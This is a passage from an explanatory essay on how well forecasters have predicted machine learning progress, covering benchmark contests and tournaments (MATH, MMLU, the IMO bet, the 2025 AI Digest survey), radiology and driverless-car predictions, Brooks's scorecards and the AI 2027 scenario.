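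Such sites typically pay according to a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier rule, for example, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty would rise to 0.25 if they said 50% and to 0.30 if they said 100%.

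The results for June 2022 were:

| Benchmark | What the program has to do | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise what people do with objects in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures that someone has altered to fool it | 70.4% | 66.6% |

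Performance improved more slowly than expected only on the robustness test. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. Calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of four independent questions this way about 5% of the time, but the MATH and MMLU questions both depended on language models, so they were probably not independent.

The contest may have made the forecasters look worse than they were, because the prizes were small and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his interval if he could have chosen any width. On MATH, he hadn't used the full width available, and he thought the result would very likely have landed above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

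Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution. The 2022 MATH score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the 2026 record. So neither the interface nor a lack of skill can explain the whole miss.

Steinhardt had expected even lower scores. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, and he said their trend, which pointed to about 80% by 2028, "just seems wild". At least one person told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were too far beyond what any program could do. But there was a precedent for a sudden rise on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the record had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

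The size of the MATH miss also depended on chance, because Google announced its result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous published record was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too optimistic. However, OpenAI's latest public model got 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues ran it on the same problems. Anyone who had published that test in time would have beaten the forecast without Google's new system.

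### How Minerva reached 50.3%

That system was Minerva, the version of the language model PaLM that Google had trained further on technical text. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), two members of the team, wrote in their announcement, *Minerva*, that many people expected mathematical reasoning to require major advances in how models are built and trained, or even "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva used neither, and it did its arithmetic in text, without a calculator.

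The team's main contribution was the training data. Programs that prepare web pages for language models usually strip out formatting, which can turn E = mc² into "E = mc2" or delete the formula entirely. Google's researchers wrote a cleaning procedure that kept the mathematical notation. They collected 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half from web pages and half from scientific papers. The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new mixture, compared with 109 billion for the middle-sized one, so it could probably have improved with more training.

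For the test, the researchers put four worked examples in front of each problem, which led the model to write out its steps. Then they took a majority vote over many attempts. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer should appear about 19 times and the most common wrong one about 6 times, so the vote will nearly always be correct. The vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number.

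The middle-sized model reached the listed answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, but the answer it gave most often was right on only 43.4%. After allowing for lucky answers, the team estimated that the model had found a sound solution to more than 68% of the problems. A better method of choosing among the attempts could therefore raise the score substantially without a better model. Anyone forecasting the next record could have learned this from the paper.

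Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised the test. They took 100 problems that it had solved in the largest share of its attempts, searched the training web pages for similar text and found none of the problems there. They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 other problems, and the model did about as well on the new versions. When they discarded every attempt that resembled the official solution, the score hardly changed. The samples were small, but they found no sign of memorisation in any of the three checks.

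In another sample of 100 problems, the middle-sized model used faulty reasoning in about 8% of its right answers, and in 30% at the hardest level. If the largest model had the same 8% rate, excluding those answers would lower its score from 50.3% to about 46%, still far above every forecast.

### The rounds for 2023, 2024 and 2025

After the 2022 result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of what the MATH and MMLU records would be in June 2023. The records on that date were 69.6% for MATH and 86.4% for MMLU, the latter set by OpenAI's GPT-4, and both fell within the middle half of his range. *AI forecasting two years in* ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of him and Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt called this too low at the time because he calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already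 give 74.2%.

He then checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. He had expected about 14 points of improvement on MATH from some mixture of better voting, more mathematical training text and better step-by-step prompting. The actual rise was about 19 points. He attributes roughly eight of these to training GPT-4 on correct solutions that a model had written out step by step, five to the model's larger size and four to a better balance between size and training data. He had forgotten that the next model would also learn from more text in general, and he had not considered that a new model might have less mathematical training than Minerva, as this one did.

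A better way of choosing among attempts would have added about another ten points, but its developers had used training data that the contest didn't allow. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's last forecast for June 2023 had a median of 76.3% and a middle 50% range of 70.7% to 79.5%. The official result of 69.6% fell just below that range. Had the contest allowed this method, the result would have been at about the upper end.

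In 2021, the forecasters expected a score of 31% on MATH in June 2024. In May 2024, Google reported that a mathematics-specialised version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6% with a single attempt at each problem and 91.1% when it could choose among 256 attempts, according to Wccftech's *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*. It's unclear whether the second score would have met the contest's rules, but both scores are far above 31%. On MMLU, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.9% in the usual test and 91.7% with a majority vote, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market*.

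By contrast, in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd predicted that the 2024 records would be 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Those forecasts were within about two percentage points of Google's best figures, though the crowd had two more years of results to work with than the 2021 forecasters.

The 2021 forecast for the last target date, June 2025, was 52%, which was more than 40 points too low. The record was already 94.8% at the start of that year, according to the result of a Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). By then, so little room for improvement was left that the question was no longer interesting. A score of 80% by 2028 had seemed wild to Steinhardt, but it was reached about four years early. In October 2025, four months after the deadline, Metaculus still listed its version of the June 2025 question as awaiting resolution.

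### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament was designed to compare 80 superforecasters with 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, whereas Steinhardt's contest mixed all kinds of forecasters together. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in discussion, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better.

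Of the tournament's 172 questions, the 38 resolved so far include four about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
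| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, but if they were, this set of outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'.

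Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from reading the news sooner. Google announced Minerva around when the first-stage forecasts were due. In that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. They raised it a good deal after the discussions. One participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

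Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The participants overestimated green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

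The typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and on such questions people can easily overthink and abandon a good default. But the no-change rule would have been a poor guide to AI, since it would have predicted that the MATH record would still be 50.3% for 2024.

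Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The institute therefore couldn't use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, as it had hoped to do.

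### A bet on Olympiad gold

The tournament's most surprising result, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, was also the subject of a public disagreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years about how suddenly AI would improve, with Christiano expecting fairly steady progress and Yudkowsky expecting larger jumps. In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would earn a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

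Christiano's comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* show how much work a precise forecast takes. He raised his initial forecast after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. The two men in the bet had never fully agreed on its wording. Christiano used the conditions of an existing challenge for AI systems, but later hoped to settle the bet on the simpler question of whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

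The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of them and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. None of the gold-level systems solved the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* gives that problem its hardest rating and reports that no model had solved it. Christiano was therefore right, at least for the 2025 contest, that solving the hardest problem was much harder than winning gold. A year later, at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence.

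Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is weak evidence of which forecaster better understands AI progress. He gave the outcome about twice the probability the other did, so someone who had thought their views equally plausible should now favour his by about two to one. Neither forecaster thought the outcome likely, and neither did the Metaculus crowd. After Minerva, the crowd's expected wait for a gold medal fell from ten years to seven, but the actual wait was three years.

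### The survey for 2025

A larger group made forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) says 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during those weeks, so the survey shows how forecasters react to a surprise.

The respondents were far from typical. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

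| Benchmark | What the program has to do | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
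| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The forecast was almost exact, but the result comes from running one model on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

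The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was excellent partly by luck, because it combined two groups with opposite errors. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% had a median around 30% below the eventual result, while those made afterwards had a median around 10% too high. A Metaculus crowd of 15 forecasters overreacted more. In February 2025 it expected 65.7%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and by March its forecast had fallen to 43.4%.

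The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had left. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not look at the trend. Others wrongly assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. A high forecast was reasonable, because companies compete hard on this benchmark and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were responsible, because earlier checks had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the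 benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A program that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%. The shortfall may be due to faulty tests rather than to models being weaker than the respondents expected.

The survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They underestimated revenue even though they were more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing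 technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks and the questions on revenue and public concern, about 77% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. The share was only 58% for revenue. Respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

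### An expert panel overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts did worse soon afterwards, when forecasting AI performance on a programming test. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competition problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the question counts the best score so far, the result for 2026 must be at least 33%.

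The evidence for this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is weaker than the percentages make it look. GPT-5.2's score is for the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, which had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The standard error of a score of five out of 15 is about 12 percentage points. The benchmark's organisers also replace the problems regularly, and a later set may be harder.

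The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. Still, the experts were too cautious. Their median forecast was a rise from one problem to two by the end of 2026, but a single model had already solved more than two before that year began.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in this wave of the panel. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress, as they had in the 2022 tournament. But the superforecasters also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them expected scores of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast.

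### Have forecasters improved?

One way to compare forecasts on different benchmarks is by the share of the actual rise that forecasters expected. In 2021 they expected the MATH record to rise by 5.8 points in a year, and it rose by 43.4, so they expected 13% of the rise. By this measure, the survey forecasts for 2025 were far better. Respondents expected 57% of the rise on Cybench, which was their worst underestimate, 74% on OSWorld and 98% on FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a larger rise than occurred.

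The improvement may not reflect better forecasting. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, and the respondents to the 2025 survey were enthusiasts who already expected fast progress. When progress is fast, such people will look accurate even if they reason no better than anyone else. The survey allows a partial check on this. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

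By late 2024 forecasters also had more past results to learn from. In 2021 only a few models had attempted MATH, and all had scored close to zero, so there was hardly any trend to extend. Since then, scores on several benchmarks had risen from low to high within two or three years. Forecasters seem to have learned to expect fast progress, and sometimes expected too much. The Metaculus forecasts for MATH in 2023 and FrontierMath in 2025 were too high, as were the survey respondents' forecasts for FrontierMath after o3. In the 2021 contest, nearly all the large errors had been underestimates.

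The expert panel's miss is evidence against a general improvement in forecasting. Its members had the same history to draw on at the end of 2025, yet they still expected scores on a new benchmark to rise slowly from a low start. Forecasters made the same mistake about MATH in 2021. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published on Open Philanthropy's website, also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not on every other kind of question.

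With so few results, chance could account for much of the pattern. Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together. If OpenAI and its rivals had released slightly weaker models that year, the same respondents would have looked too optimistic on nearly everything.

Steinhardt ended his review of the 2022 results by asking whether machine learning systems could improve at forecasting as quickly as they had at mathematics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the best systems had probably matched top human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark of questions about future events. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputed the comparison. *The copier line* (2026) reports that the human scores came from a single round of forecasts in July 2024,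 while the AI systems had kept improving for two years.

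## Where was machine learning slower than experts predicted?

Machine learning has often progressed more slowly than predicted when the prediction was about a whole job or a public service instead of a test score. Geoffrey Hinton expected computers to outdo radiologists by about 2021, yet American hospitals were still hiring more radiologists in 2025. Companies promised driverless cars for dates from 2017 onwards. Driverless taxis now operate in 15 American cities, but they arrived years late and still get remote help from humans.

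### Chess champion within ten years

The best-known early example comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, founders of symbolic AI. In a November 1957 speech that the two published the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

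Simon and Newell's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, a well-known open problem in algebra, although people had posed the question. Their predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score. Simon and Newell had relevant expertise, since their own program had already proved dozens of theorems from a famous logic textbook. However, they were predicting the success of symbolic programs, not of machine learning.

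### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in late 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than the year before, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, even though it was using more than 250 AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

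He was close to right about some images. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University ran a trial in which a program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist still read every mammogram, but a second read only the riskiest ones. The first results, published in 2023 and covering 80,000 women, showed 44% fewer readings and more cancers found (6.1 per thousand women, against 5.1 with ordinary screening). The final results, published in 2026, showed about 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings.

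Good results on one set of pictures may also not carry over to another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital.

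Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which it took 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. If software removed 44% of all reading, as in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's hours. A moderate rise in the number of scans would fill those hours.

Hinton's five-year forecast was therefore wrong, and his ten-year limit ran out in late 2026. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than the forecast behind it. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a country that had followed the advice would have begun to run short of them at about the time Hinton expected machines to take over.

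### Promised dates for driverless cars

Predictions about self-driving cars came from people with inside knowledge and often a commercial interest. Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. John Zimmer was president of the ride-hailing company Lyft.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence | About 2019 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
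| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | 2017 | Not by then |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 |

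The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a longer list of such predictions since 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts twenty by major executives, eighteen of them due by the end of 2025. None had come true by his standard, which doesn't allow remote human help.

Waymo's driverless taxi service was nevertheless substantial by late 2026. It has carried passengers in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, and it operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026).

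Waymo does not currently offer freeway rides. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states. Three of its taxis had driven into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo had also halted freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones, and the new incidents came after it had tried to correct them.

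### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists them with their original dates, including these:

| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs began three months before |
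| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 |

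Brooks did far better than the executives, but the form of his predictions helped. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. His forecast for electric cars will therefore count as correct, even though he calls it "way too optimistic".

Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction about a taxi service that can go anywhere in a given area. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like what he described, eight years before he expected it. He doesn't count the prediction as a failure because people help the cars remotely and because the cars still stop in fewer places than human drivers would. However, he now accepts cars with remote help for his prediction about 50 cities. By that standard, the taxi prediction would have failed, or nearly failed.

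Remote help also seems to be rarer than Brooks thought. In January 2026 he wrote that it was believed to happen every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from the state's regulator for July to September. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 200 miles. The count may leave out help that didn't require a stop, but Brooks would be right only if it left out the great majority of cases.

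Brooks also underestimated how fast Waymo would spread. He expected it to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and argued that it couldn't then grow fivefold in a year to reach 50 before 2028. From 15 cities, it would need to grow a little more than threefold. That is still unlikely, but he declared the prediction settled 18 months early, based on a number that was soon out of date.

Brooks was also too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later, on 3 September, Tesla began commercial service with a small number of these cars in Austin, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The agency was opening an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the cars. *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*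 (2026), from the enthusiast site Teslarati, reports that Tesla had registered 773 of them in Texas by mid-November, although registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers. Brooks could still argue that this wasn't a "realistic" deployment.

Brooks also grades himself generously on language models. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. The excitement about them came when he predicted, but they are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard, so the field hadn't moved beyond deep learning.

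### The Metaculus tournament

Individual predictions like these can't show whether forecasters generally expect too much or too little. A tournament on Metaculus gives better evidence because the organisers chose all the questions in advance. It offered cash prizes and had 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023), which commissioned the forecasts, published an analysis of those 69.

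The analysis looks at where each result fell in the crowd's forecast. Over all 69 questions, the results were spread about evenly across the percentiles, with no sign of bias. But the questions fell into four groups, and the groups differed:

| Subject | Example | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or images | Expected too little progress |
| Computing | Total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Expected too much |
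| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
| Economic measures | Stock market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, possibly by chance |

Pooling the questions hid these errors because they cancelled out. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. More results fell below the 10th percentile of its forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

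AI may be improving quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. The review considers this explanation but questions some of the measures. The supercomputers seem to be used mostly for scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't have graphics processors. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Nearly all the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how its success affected investment.

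The crowd's forecasts were also not very informative. About 30% did no better than assigning equal probability to every value in the allowed range, and the crowd's average score was lower than that of Metaculus forecasts on other subjects.

### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. The scenario contains many numbers, so its authors could check it, and they report the results for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

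For each number, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. If a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a year but rose by 13, the pace was 65% of the prediction, which is also roughly their overall result. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of software faults, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. However, OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion.

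The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each subject first to keep computing power from dominating. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Some of the shortfall also arose because the authors later decided they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. As a result, the speedup at the end of the year was close to their original estimate for the beginning. One of them wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason for a very low score on that measure.

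In July 2026 the authors gave a preliminary update that put the overall pace nearer to 75%. Even 65% of the scenario's pace is fast, because the scenario was so extreme. Stretching its timetable to match would move the leap from automated programming to vastly superhuman AI from 2027 to some time between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

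The scenario wasn't quite a forecast either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the full automation of programming was in the early 2030s when they graded the scenario.

Other predictions for 2025 missed by much more. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" that year as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof-checking program as well as he could. The company did not achieve this by then. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem,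 one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. None did that year, but this is the weakest evidence of the three because a forecaster who gives 60% chances should be wrong four times in ten.

### Why a list of surprises can't give a rate

People retell the story of Goodfellow's first GAN because it worked. If a student had tried an equally doubtful idea that night and got only noise, he would have had no reason to email the laboratory, and nobody would have interviewed him about it eleven years later.

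Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas that their colleagues doubt, and 20 of them work. Ten of the successes become well known, along with two of the 980 failures. Someone who collects these twelve cases will find that the doubters were wrong in 83% of them, although they were wrong about only 2% of the 1,000 ideas.

If 200 of the ideas worked instead, but people still remembered only ten successes and two failures, the doubters would have been wrong ten times as often as before, yet the collection of stories would look the same. Checking each story more carefully wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know how many doubted ideas people tried and how many of those failed.

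Lists of broken promises are also selective. People remember Musk's and Hinton's mistakes because both men are famous, and Brooks collected the executives' predictions to show how strong the hype had been. Nobody had reason to quote an engineer who correctly said in 2016 that driverless taxis would take until the 2020s.

### Is there a pattern?

The most plausible common factor is the need for reliability. A benchmark score is an average, so a program that fails on one example in a hundred still gets 99%. A taxi service also has to handle rare situations, which a large fleet meets often. If the fleet drives 33.3 million miles a quarter in California alone, something that happens once in a million miles will happen there about 33 times a quarter.

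Waymo's failures fit this description. Its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, however, the cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights in a day, and so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists other failures, including cars that entered flooded streets or passed school buses that were letting children on or off. Hubbard reports that Waymo's collision rate in California meanwhile fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. The service had become safer on average, but its failures in construction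 zones still led the regulator to block it from freeways.

The difficulty of physical work is a weaker explanation for slow progress. It fits the laundry and LEGO milestones from the 2016 survey, and Brooks says that no robot can yet dependably help an elderly person out of bed. But it doesn't fit radiology software, which only has to process images, or work on resisting deliberately altered images, where progress was also slower than forecast in 2022.

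Slow adoption doesn't explain all the cases either. Hospitals adopted AI without replacing radiologists, and AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly twice what forecasters expected. The programming assistant Claude Code grew more than tenfold in three months that year, according to a company statement quoted by the AI Futures Project. The consequences of mistakes may explain much of the difference between fields. A programmer can run generated code and discard it if it fails, but a passenger in a self-driving car can't undo a wrong turn into a construction zone.

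## Why is progress in machine learning hard to forecast?

People misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, experts reason from the methods they know, and famous benchmarks attract money. Skills can also appear suddenly as networks grow, and scores don't always measure what they seem to. Each of these explanations fits some of the earlier cases but not others.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

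In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play board games like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has worked on animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and walk without noticing how complicated it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people aren't very good at it and therefore find it difficult.

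This fits the milestones from the 2016 survey. Researchers expected robots to fold laundry by 2022 and AI to match the best Putnam contestants by 2050, but AI reached the mathematics milestone first. It doesn't fit ImageNet, because neural networks learned to name the object in a photograph, which a small child can do, years before they could solve competition problems.

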